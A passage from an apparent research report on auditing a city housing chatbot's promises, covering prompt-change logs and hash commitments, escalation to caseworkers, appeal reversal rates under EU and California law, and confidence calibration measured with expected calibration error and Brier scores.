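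Neumann and colleagues raise a different doubt about publishing prompts. They reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about how reliably a system prompt controls a model. A resident who reads a new line in the log knows what the city asked for, but not whether the chatbot does it. That is a good reason to include test results in each entry, but a poor reason to keep prompts secret, because without the log nobody would know that a new test was due.

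### What a published hash proves

A deployer can commit itself to a secret text by publishing a hash of it. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI services, gives the usual form:

c = Hash(m ‖ r)

Here m is the text, r is a random string, and ‖ joins them end to end. The city publishes c and keeps m and r. Later it gives m and r to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and checks that it matches c. Without the random string, an outsider who knew all of a prompt except a sum of money could guess the sum by hashing the text with $400, $500 and so on until one hash matched.

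*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines two properties of such a commitment. It is hiding, because c reveals nothing about the text, and binding, because finding a second text that fits the same c is computationally infeasible. If an outside archive saved the hash on 6 May, the auditor knows that the city had settled on that exact wording by then. An auditor who has read a prompt in confidence can also put its hash on the certificate, so residents can compare it with the hash of the version the city says is in use.

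The hash doesn't prove which prompt the chatbot used. The city could publish the hash of a harmless prompt and run a different one, and every later check of the hash would succeed. It could also publish the hashes of three prompts and show the auditor only the most flattering one, unless it has to reveal all three. A series of hashes also doesn't prove that the list is complete, just as an intact log can lack entries.

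Linking a prompt to a reply requires evidence recorded when the model produces the reply. In the design described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the computer that runs the model signs a single hash covering the system prompt, the inputs, the model and the output. This method, called hardware attestation, relies on a protected part of the processor that the operator can't secretly alter. According to *IMMACULATE*, it runs at close to normal speed but requires trust in the hardware. Mathematical proofs of the same computation offer stronger guarantees but require much more computation.

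The developer would have to provide attestation, since the model runs on its machines, and attestation would cover only signed replies. It would not cover changes the housing office's filter made to a reply afterwards. A lighter scheme, *AEX* (2026), adds signed hashes to ordinary API traffic. It always covers the request as the client sees it, but a hash of the final request, after any rewriting along the way, is optional. A resident's software has access only to the resident's question, so only the optional hash would cover the city's prompt.

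### Watching from outside

Outsiders can also look for changes on their own. The study of 189 endpoints did this by requesting a single token (a word or piece of a word) and recording the probabilities the model gave to the possible choices. A shift in those probabilities suggests something has changed. The method costs very little, but it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, and public chatbots normally don't show them.

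*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by searching for inputs on which the model is almost evenly split between two next tokens. When the model's settings allow little randomness, even a tiny change can alter which token it picks, so the tester needs only the replies.

Neither method identifies why replies changed. An auditor who noticed a shift in the housing chatbot's replies couldn't tell whether it came from a new prompt, a new model or an updated benefit rule. A prompt edit about evictions might also leave the replies to the test inputs unchanged. Contracts can be an obstacle too. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read as forbidding it. For the city, a daily test would work best as an alarm, with the auditor investigating any day when replies shifted but the log had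 no entry.

### Changes to the promise itself

A deployer could keep a perfect log while quietly rewriting its promise, for example from logging "every change" to logging "every significant change". Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often something similar happens to safety frameworks, the documents that state how leading AI developers will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu compared successive versions of these frameworks and checked whether each developer's account of the revision identified the changes.

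On the strict reading, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were silent. The developers' accounts did not mention 118 of these (30% of all material changes) at all. For the other 134, they referred to the general kind of commitment but not to the specific change. For instance, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" with "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, which would not lead a reader to expect that a number had been removed.

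Changes that weakened or removed a commitment were silent 70% of the time, compared with 52% for changes that strengthened one. This doesn't show that anyone meant to hide them, and Zhu doesn't claim it does. AI models did the first coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. The models disagreed with Zhu fairly often about whether an account had identified a change fully or only partly, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure.

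Redlines, which mark the differences between old and new text, solved most of the problem of undisclosed changes. In one Anthropic revision, the redline showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries omitted two of them on the strict reading. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, and 58 of the 86 material changes were undisclosed by the same standard. The housing office should publish a redline whenever it edits a promise and keep the old versions online.

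### A gap in the draft standard

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the latest draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides templates for documenting datasets and models but no standard form that a city could use for its log of prompt changes. The draft, numbered AI 300-1, defines a model as its architecture and parameters. It leaves whole systems to future work because NIST considers documentation practices for them less mature. Prompts and filters are therefore outside its scope, and a deployer could fully complete the model template without mentioning either.

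CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked for clearer guidance on systems when NIST published an earlier outline. NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026 and plans a revision that may be final. The draft recommends that documents an organisation presents as current should match the latest version, which would suit a prompt log well.

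### The prompt-change promise, rewritten

The housing office has a simple way to find out which prompt was in use, because its software sends the prompt to the developer with each request. If the developer stores a hash of the prompt it receives, it creates a second record without having to keep residents' conversations. The promise could then read:

- Policy and version: policy C-1, version 1. The prompt is all the fixed text that the city's software sends to the model, including tool descriptions and example answers. Within one working day of putting a new version into service, the city publishes an entry with the six fields in the table above. It may withhold passages that would help people commit fraud, provided that it marks the gaps and publishes a hash of the full text. A new model version needs an entry as well.
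- Actions and period: every prompt and model version that the public chatbot used from 1 April to 30 June 2026. (The March tests required a fixed configuration.)
- Obtainable records with named writers: the city's log, with daily copies by an outside archive; the full text of each version, which the city shows the auditor in confidence; the developer's record of the time, model version and prompt hash for each request; and the developer's invoices, which give the number of requests.
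- Decision rule: one prompt or model version in the developer's record without a complete and timely log entry contradicts the claim. The claim is supported if every version has such an entry, the number of requests matches the invoices, and the auditor's test messages all appear in the record. Otherwise it is undecidable.

To check that the chatbot doesn't send some conversations elsewhere, the auditor sends 300 test messages, each containing a unique code, through the public web page at random times and asks the developer to find them. If all 300 turn up, probably fewer than 1% of messages are taking another route.

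If the prompt contained the date or a resident's name, its hash would change with every conversation, so the software has to send such details separately. The city should also log changes to its search tool and filter, but only the city keeps those records, so the auditor reports on them separately from its verdict. The developer may also add instructions that the city never sees.

The web page could read: "Within one working day, we publish every version of the instructions we give the assistant. An auditor compared our list for April to June with the developer's records and found nothing missing. The developer may add instructions that we can't see."

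## Promises of human handover and user appeal: evidence from case records

Two of the city's promises depend on a person stepping in. "Urgent eviction cases go to a caseworker" describes escalation, in which the system passes a conversation or decision to a person. "You can contest any answer" describes contestation, in which a user challenges an answer and a reviewer has the power to change it. An auditor's test requests can show whether the chatbot recognises an urgent case, but the auditor needs case records to find out whether a caseworker dealt with a real one. Most of those records exist only because the system detected the case.

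### What counts as a handover

The word "urgent" needs to be defined by facts that a reader could find in the conversation. "The tenant has a court hearing or an eviction date within ten days" and "the landlord has changed the locks" are much better criteria than "the tenant seems distressed", because two readers would often disagree about distress. Many tenants will mention a hearing halfway through a question about payment dates, and Liu and colleagues found that chatbots make far more mistakes when several rules apply to one message.

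The office also has to decide what "go to a caseworker" means. It could refer to any of these events:

| Event | Record | What may still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot displayed a phone number | Transcript | The tenant never rang, or nobody answered |
| The software put the case in the queue | Queue log | No caseworker opened it |
| A caseworker opened the case | Sign-in record | The caseworker closed it without replying |
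| A caseworker replied | Sent message, with its time | The reply was a template that ignored the hearing date |
| A caseworker acted on the case | Housing file | The action came after the hearing |

A tenant who is shown a phone number still has to pursue the case, whereas the office becomes responsible for the next step once a caseworker takes it. An office that promises a caseworker will take the case but counts displayed phone numbers will look much better than it is. The software can also produce the first two records without any human involvement, so they can't prove that a person took the case, just as the click in the email example could not prove an approval.

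The fairest starting point for a time limit is the message that first met the trigger. If the clock starts when the software tags the case as urgent, and a chatbot takes 40 minutes to detect a hearing date, those 40 minutes don't count toward the limit.

Average waiting times can also mislead, because they leave out cases that never got a reply. If caseworkers reply to 80 of 100 urgent cases after an average of 30 minutes and never reply to the other 20, the reported average is still 30 minutes. The office should instead measure the share of all urgent cases that got a reply within the limit.

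### The cases nobody passed on

Suppose the chatbot holds 10,000 conversations and escalates 120 of them, and caseworkers agree that 110 of those were urgent. The office could truthfully report that 92% of its escalations were correct. But the queue's records would look the same whether the chatbot had missed five urgent cases or 500, so somebody has to read conversations it did not escalate to find out how many it missed.

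The auditor therefore draws 500 at random from the other 9,880, and caseworkers find 5 that should have reached them. Scaling up gives:

missed cases ≈ 9,880 × 5 / 500 ≈ 99

share caught ≈ 110 / (110 + 99) ≈ 53%

So the chatbot with the 92% figure missed nearly half of the urgent cases, though this estimate is rough because it depends on only five conversations. The exact 95% interval for 5 in 500 is about 0.33% to 2.3%, which means the chatbot missed between 32 and 229 urgent cases and caught between about 32% and 77% of them.

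Reading more conversations narrows the range slowly. If caseworkers read 2,000 and found 20 urgent ones, the range would still be about 42% to 65%. Searching where missed cases are likely to be is more efficient. Suppose 600 of the 9,880 conversations contain a word such as "eviction", "court" or "locks". Caseworkers read all 600 and find 90 urgent cases, then read 500 drawn at random from the remaining 9,280 and find none. By the 3/n rule, at most about 56 urgent cases remain among those 9,280. The chatbot therefore caught between 43% and 55% of urgent cases, and the caseworkers read only 1,100 conversations. The random sample is still necessary because the word list may omit terms tenants use to describe an eviction, particularly in Vietnamese. An automated grader could replace the word list, but the auditor would still need a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag.

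Counting missed cases also lowers the on-time rate. If caseworkers replied within an hour to 99 of the 110 urgent cases they received, the office could report that 90% were answered on time. The rate is 47% when all of the roughly 209 urgent cases are counted.

Some tenants will leave the chat before they mention a hearing, perhaps because the first answer was useless, and reviewers can't identify those cases from the transcripts. A tenants' advice service could ask clients who face eviction whether they used the chatbot and whether a caseworker contacted them. Its clients aren't a random sample of tenants, but its notes are an independent record, and a handful of missed cases in them would be a good reason to investigate further.

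### Crisis referrals and what California counts

Research on chatbots in crises has mostly tested whether they offer a contact. In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) tested 29 chatbots by simulating users at increasing risk of suicide. None met the full criteria for an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard, and the researchers judged the other 14 inadequate, often because they failed to give emergency contact details. Newer models may well do better, but this kind of test can't show whether anyone answers when a user calls.

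*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle requests they shouldn't simply answer. Four models each received 91 invented prompts in which goals conflicted, the people affected disagreed, or essential information was missing. In one, a hospital's compliance lead wants a quick briefing for the board about a suspected data leak before anyone has confirmed what leaked. Suitable responses included asking a question, declining to answer, or escalating. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the problem properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes.

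Bao and colleagues call this a demonstration rather than a benchmark, and the models were not products with handover instructions. Still, it gives the housing office a small reason to write explicit triggers instead of telling its chatbot to "escalate when appropriate".

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. To run one, operators must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and publish its details online. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service, so a housing chatbot would probably be exempt.

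From 1 July 2027 operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention must publish the data. The law rarely requires operators to count anything like escalations, but this count will be hard to interpret. The report is limited to the number of referrals and descriptions of the operator's protocols, so it will not show how many people used the chatbot, how many were at risk or how many of those the chatbot missed. If referrals doubled, the cause could be more users, more distress or a more sensitive detector. An operator whose chatbot missed nine in ten at-risk users could report fewer referrals than a careful competitor and look safer.

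In September 2026 California added stronger rules for children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is less strict. When an operator determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, if that doesn't endanger the child, or give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with a crisis helpline, or both. Neither step requires anyone at the company to take over the conversation.

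The new law also requires operators to keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. That duty begins once the operator has given notice of a threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It doesn't cover conversations in which the chatbot overlooked the danger and which nobody later connected to an injury, but an auditor would need those to estimate how many cases the chatbot missed. The law requires independent child-safety audits, so an auditor could ask for a random sample, but the reports sent to the Attorney General are confidential.

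### Logs and oversight under the EU's AI Act

European law addresses human involvement through requirements for system design. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events over their lifetime. Zhao and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. A chatbot could log every message without recording when a caseworker took over.

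According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limitations, disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of that bias, and that the awareness requirement is difficult to enforce.

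A housing office could give its staff every power in Article 14, and a caseworker with 90 cases in the queue might still accept all of the software's recommendations. The law lets staff override the software, but only case records can show whether they did.

These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

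Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. It may not cover a chatbot that only explains the rules, but it probably would cover one that recommends whether to stop a tenant's payments. A European city would therefore have to determine which kind it has before citing either article on its web page.

### What an appeal has to include

A feedback inbox, which US procurement rules accept, lets people complain without obliging anyone to change anything. Contestation requires more. The housing office's promise needs all of the following:

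- Notice: tenants learn, next to the answer and in their own language, that they can challenge it and how.
- Reasons: the office explains which rule the answer relied on, so that the tenant has something to argue with.
- A reviewer with authority: the person who reads the challenge can change the answer and any decision that followed from it.
- A deadline: the review ends while its result can still help.
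- A remedy: the office corrects the answer and repairs the damage, for example by accepting a form that arrived late because the chatbot gave the wrong date.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to a clear explanation of some decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't include a review, a deadline or a remedy.

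An anonymous guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*, contrasts this right with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person took part, so a city couldn't avoid it just by having a caseworker sign off on the software's recommendation.

The starting date is less clear. The guide gives 2 August 2026, and the regulation that postponed Articles 12 and 14 doesn't list Article 86 among the delayed provisions. But it does delay the section that classifies systems as high-risk, and Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems. A deployer could therefore argue that the right applies to no systems until December 2027. Whatever the date, Article 86 usually wouldn't cover the most likely complaint about a housing chatbot, a wrong answer to a general question, because no decision is involved.

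Companies can be held liable under ordinary law for wrong answers from their chatbots. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers, and it replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. According to another page on the airline's website, customers could not apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline later argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812 in damages, interest and fees.

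The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it illustrates the remedy and the evidence. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat, whereas a tenant without one would depend on the office's own transcripts. The ruling also came about 15 months after the original conversation, and few tenants facing eviction could wait that long.

### What a low reversal rate can mean

A low reversal rate on appeal does not by itself show that an AI system is accurate, though deployers will be tempted to cite it as evidence. Suppose tenants challenge 200 of a city chatbot's answers in a month and reviewers reverse six, or 3%. The city could present this as evidence that the chatbot is nearly always right, but the rate could also be this low if reviewers routinely sided with the software, if tenants with good grounds gave up because the form was too long, or if staff, to their credit, had corrected the obvious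 mistakes before formal review.

A high reversal rate is also ambiguous, because it could come from a bad chatbot or from a good one whose users challenge only plainly wrong answers.

Blind re-review can distinguish between these explanations. The auditor mixes all 200 contested answers with 400 chosen at random from the uncontested ones. Independent housing advisers judge each answer against the benefit rules, without knowing whether a tenant contested it or what the first reviewer decided. Ideally, they write down their own answer before they see the chatbot's, because automation bias can affect them too.

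Suppose the advisers find that 40 of the 200 contested answers were wrong. The city's reviewers corrected at most six of those, so the 3% reversal rate came from weak reviewing. If the advisers had found only seven wrong answers, 3% would have been close to the right rate.

The uncontested answers may matter more. Suppose the advisers judge 8 of the 400 wrong, or 2%. If the chatbot gave 12,800 uncontested answers that month, about 256 of them were wrong (the 95% range is roughly 110 to 500). The appeals process then corrected six of about 296 wrong answers, and could have corrected at most 40, because tenants challenged only that many.

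### Evidence from social media appeals

The public record of appeals against social media platforms' decisions is far larger than any for chatbot answers. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge decisions about their posts and accounts, first with the platform and then with an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases.

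Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation in general, because people appeal when they think they have a case, and those who go on to an outside body are a smaller and more determined group. The 30% also depends on the platforms' judgement of their own mistakes.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), from one of the outside bodies, shows how much a reversal rate can depend on missing records. Between April 2025 and March 2026 the centre issued more than 10,200 decisions:

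| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Never received the content and decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre saw the content in 2,907 decisions and overturned the platform in 59% of them. If default decisions are included, the platforms lost 88% of the time. The same table also gives a figure more favourable to the platforms, which is that the centre examined the content and found a mistake in only 17% of all its decisions.

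A default decision is a sensible rule for an appeal, because it goes against the party that should have supplied the missing record, but it is a poor basis for judging conduct. An audit would class the 7,378 disputes as undecidable and report the platforms' failure to supply the content as a separate finding. The housing office could use both rules. If it can't produce a transcript, the tenant wins the challenge, but the audit doesn't count the case as a wrong answer.

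Overturn rates also vary widely by type of decision. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63% of the decisions it reviewed to leave content up, 52% of those to remove content, and 35% of those to suspend accounts. But for suspensions, the platforms supplied enough material for it to decide fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes, and nobody knows whether those cases resemble the rest.

Winning an appeal doesn't always change anything, because the outside bodies' decisions aren't binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body that employs some of them. TikTok ended up handling the content as the body recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Complainants got what they had asked for in 69% of TikTok cases and below 7% of Meta cases. The other authors work for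 Tremau, which sells moderation software, so both groups benefit if platforms invest more in handling disputes. The differences between platforms are still too large to ignore, so a city's claim about appeals has to cover the remedy as well as the ruling.

Early corrections also complicate the reversal rate in practice. At User Rights, 35.8% of completed cases ended because the platform changed its decision at the start of the process. The share was more than half for one platform and about 2% for another. A housing office should therefore record informal corrections separately, so that fixing mistakes quickly doesn't make its reviewers look idle.

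User Rights also declared 4,281 of 8,749 cases inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside the law's scope. A city that promises review of "any answer" would break that promise if it turned away half the challenges, and it should publish how many it rejects and why.

Social media is only a limited comparison for a benefits chatbot. A person whose post disappears normally knows it, and the law requires the platform to tell them how to challenge the decision. If a chatbot tells a tenant that the appeal deadline is 60 days away when it is really 30, the tenant has no reason to complain and may discover the mistake only after missing the deadline. A lack of complaints is therefore much weaker evidence that a chatbot is working properly. Restoring a post also undoes much of the harm, while a corrected answer doesn't help a tenant whose hearing has passed. Appeals Centre Europe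 took 65 days on average to issue a decision, and even ten days would be too long for a tenant with a court date next week.

### The handover promise, rewritten

A single month may contain few urgent cases, so the office's new claim covers the same three months as its prompt log:

- Policy and version: policy H-1, version 1. A conversation is urgent if the tenant mentions a court hearing or eviction date within ten days, a lockout, or a landlord cutting off water or heating. A caseworker must send a personal reply within one hour of that message. If the office is closed, the chatbot gives an emergency number at once, and the hour starts when the office opens.
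- Actions and period: every conversation with the public chatbot from 1 April to 30 June 2026, about 39,000 in all.
- Obtainable records with named writers: transcripts from the web server, which an outside company runs; the queue's log of sign-ins and sent messages; and the developer's count of requests, to check that no conversations are missing. Two outside housing advisers decide which conversations were urgent.
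- Decision rule: the city claims that caseworkers replied in time to at least 80% of urgent conversations. The advisers read every escalated conversation, every other one containing a term from a published list in three languages, and 1,500 drawn at random from the rest. The random sample gives a 95% upper bound and a 95% lower bound on the missed cases in that last group. The records support the claim if the share is at least 80% with the upper bound, and contradict it if the share is below 80% even with the lower bound. Any other result is undecidable.

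Suppose the first two groups contain 780 urgent conversations, of which 750 got a reply in time, and the last group has 36,000 conversations. If the 1,500 conversations sampled at random from the last group include no urgent case, at most about 72 remain unseen, and the share of urgent conversations answered in time is at least 750 / 852, or 88%. Three urgent cases in the random sample would raise the upper bound on unseen cases to about 186 and lower the minimum share to 78%, so the advisers would have to read more conversations. The chatbot in the earlier example would fail this test because caseworkers replied in time to only about 70% of urgent cases, even with the most favourable estimate of missed cases.

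An 80% target may seem low for people who could lose their homes, and the office should aim higher once it knows its real figure. It could also add a button marked "I have a court or eviction date", so that fewer tenants depend on the chatbot to detect that their case is urgent. The web page could then carry this warning: "Use the button or call us if you have a court or eviction date. The assistant misses some urgent cases."

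### The appeal promise, rewritten

The original wording, "You can contest any answer", is broad but mostly sound. It lacks a procedure:

- Policy and version: policy R-1, version 1. Every answer carries a link for challenging it, in the language of the conversation. Within five working days, or one if the tenant faces a deadline within ten days, a caseworker with authority to change the result sends a written decision and the rule behind it. If the answer was wrong, the office corrects it and, where the law allows, restores any deadline or payment the tenant lost by relying on it.
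- Actions and period: every challenge that tenants submit from 1 April to 30 June 2026, including those the office rejects as out of scope.
- Obtainable records with named writers: the receipts that the web server emails to tenants, with a copy to the auditor; the caseworkers' decisions; the benefit files, which show whether a remedy followed; and the judgements of two outside advisers who re-review answers blind.
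- Decision rule: the records support the claim if at least 95% of challenges got a reasoned decision on time, every successful challenge led to the remedy the policy requires, and the advisers disagree with no more than 12 of 200 randomly chosen decisions. Fewer than 95% on time, one missing remedy, or 28 or more disagreements contradicts it. Any other result is undecidable.

The auditor uses the limits of 12 and 28 to test whether reviewers get fewer than 10% of challenges wrong. If the true rate is exactly 10%, each limit has at most a 5% chance of giving the wrong result. The auditor mixes in 400 uncontested answers so that the advisers don't know which ones tenants contested. The advisers judge the chatbot's answer in every case, and the auditor then compares their judgement with the caseworker's decision, if there was one.

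Errors among the 400 don't affect the verdict, because this promise covers only challenged answers. The city should still publish that error rate next to the reversal rate, so tenants can see how often the chatbot is wrong when nobody complains.

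## Claims to be candid about uncertainty: evidence from calibration data

The housing office also promises that "The assistant is candid about what it does not know." This matters because tenants seldom challenge a wrong answer that sounds certain. Other deployers call their systems "truthful" or say that they "acknowledge uncertainty", and US federal buyers ask for both under the heading "truth-seeking". These are partly claims about values, because people disagree about how much doubt an adviser should volunteer. But if a system expresses confidence in its answers, an auditor can count how often the confident answers are right.

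### Comparing confidence with results

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. A well-calibrated model that gives its answers an 80% chance of being correct gets 80% of them right (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*). To measure calibration, the auditor asks the system questions with known answers and has it state its confidence in each reply as a percentage. The auditor then groups the replies by percentage and calculates the share of correct answers in each group.

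Suppose the chatbot answers 500 questions. It gives 200 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 300 at 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = sum of (group's share of all answers) × |share right − stated confidence|

ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.06

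To find the direction of the error, which the ECE doesn't show, the auditor subtracts the overall share of correct answers (66%) from the average confidence (72%) and finds that the chatbot is overconfident by 6 percentage points.

AI systems give many different confidence levels, so auditors sort them into bins, and the choice of bins can change the expected calibration error (ECE). If 100 answers at 95% confidence are right 85% of the time, and 100 answers at 85% are right 95% of the time, the ECE is 0.10 with bins 10 points wide. With bins 20 points wide, the two errors cancel out and the ECE is zero.

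The Brier score avoids bins:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the total, while a right one adds 0.01. Lower scores are better, and the 500 answers above score 0.228. If an answer's chance of being right is q, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. A system therefore can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

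A system can be perfectly calibrated without helping users judge which answers are more reliable. If the chatbot had attached 66% confidence to all 500 answers, tenants would have had no way to distinguish between them, yet its ECE would be zero and its Brier score would be 0.224, slightly better than before. Stating 75% for the first group and 60% for the second would also give an ECE of zero, with a Brier score of 0.219. Because the two Brier scores are so close, the auditor should publish the results for each group as well as the scores.

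### How well models state their confidence

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, in a study with a preregistered analysis. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The error depended on difficulty. In one task, models guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% on average, but the real chance was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real chance was 92.0%. A housing office could therefore make its chatbot look overconfident or underconfident by choosing harder or easier test questions.

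The study also left out 54 replies such as "maybe" and "I'm not sure", because the researchers had set no rule for scoring them. That was reasonable for their purposes, but an audit of candour can't discard replies that express doubt, so auditors need to decide in advance how to score them.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Some were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Anyone who picked at random and always stated 25% would expect a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while the newer and smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

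ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration diverge, because its Brier score matched the best-calibrated model's to three decimal places. Their scoring of refusals is also debatable. They counted each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, but most refusals on questions about the wording of books came from copyright concerns rather than uncertainty.

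Small models can be much worse calibrated. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. An office that switched to a smaller, cheaper model could lose whatever information it was getting from the model's confidence percentages.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but that their stated confidence follows a separate, almost unrelated signal. An auditor can measure calibration without access to either signal by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Checking a promise that the chatbot "reports its real level of certainty" would require access to the model's internals.

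### Good averages and bad topics

Averages can hide poor calibration on one subject, just as they can hide a gap between languages. Suppose the chatbot states 80% confidence on 1,000 answers and gets 800 right. It could be right on 738 of 900 answers about payment dates (82%) but only 62 of 100 about evictions. The test should also include questions from anxious tenants, because *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious.

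Calibration also differs between languages. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared 23 versions of open models in seven languages. Calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French, and it still differed by language after they adjusted for differences in accuracy. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the languages did not include Spanish or Vietnamese.

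Terranova and colleagues also found that on multiple-choice questions, stated percentages were the worst calibrated of the signals they compared, behind hedging words, agreement between repeated answers, and the probabilities the model assigned to the options. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better than such probabilities in the three models where they could compare them, but they had the models reason in writing first, which can push the probability of the final answer towards certainty. The disagreement hardly matters for a public chatbot, since tenants see only the words.

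### How people read expressions of doubt

A chatbot whose probabilities are well calibrated can still mislead people when it puts them into words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people attach substantially different numbers to the same expression of likelihood, and finds that models assign higher probabilities to these expressions than people usually do. For example, a chatbot might call an outcome "unlikely" when it estimates a 30% chance, while the user takes the word to mean 10%.

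Expressions of uncertainty can also read differently across languages. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers how confident an AI model seemed in 80 answers per language. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least certain expressions than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into the most certain ones. Each language had only seven to ten usable annotators, and some expressions may have been unnatural because an AI model wrote them.

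Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how people respond when a model expresses confidence or doubt. They first had GPT-4o, now an old model, answer exam questions and include a phrase showing how sure it was. About 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. They then showed bilingual participants the start of an AI's answer to a hard trivia question and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so although GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, the extra hedging didn't reduce the risk of overreliance.

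Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely on plain answers, with no expression of confidence, even more than on emphatic ones. An audit that examined only answers containing words such as "probably" or "certainly" would miss the answers people rely on most.

Hedging is useful when it falls on the answers that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which hedges were placed on exactly the 36 wrong turns in a joint task. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct turns. When the hedges came from the AI's own measure of uncertainty, they fell on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones, and had no significant effect. Acceptance fell about as much for correct turns as for the wrong ones it flagged, so a larger study might have found only that people became more suspicious of all turns,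 correct or not. A chatbot that ends every answer with "please check this" could also make people more suspicious of all its answers.

### Declining to answer

Candour also includes saying "I don't know", which calibration doesn't measure. A system that answers every question and gives its guesses 30% confidence is well calibrated if 30% of them are right. Another system might decline most questions it can't answer but be overconfident in the answers it does give.

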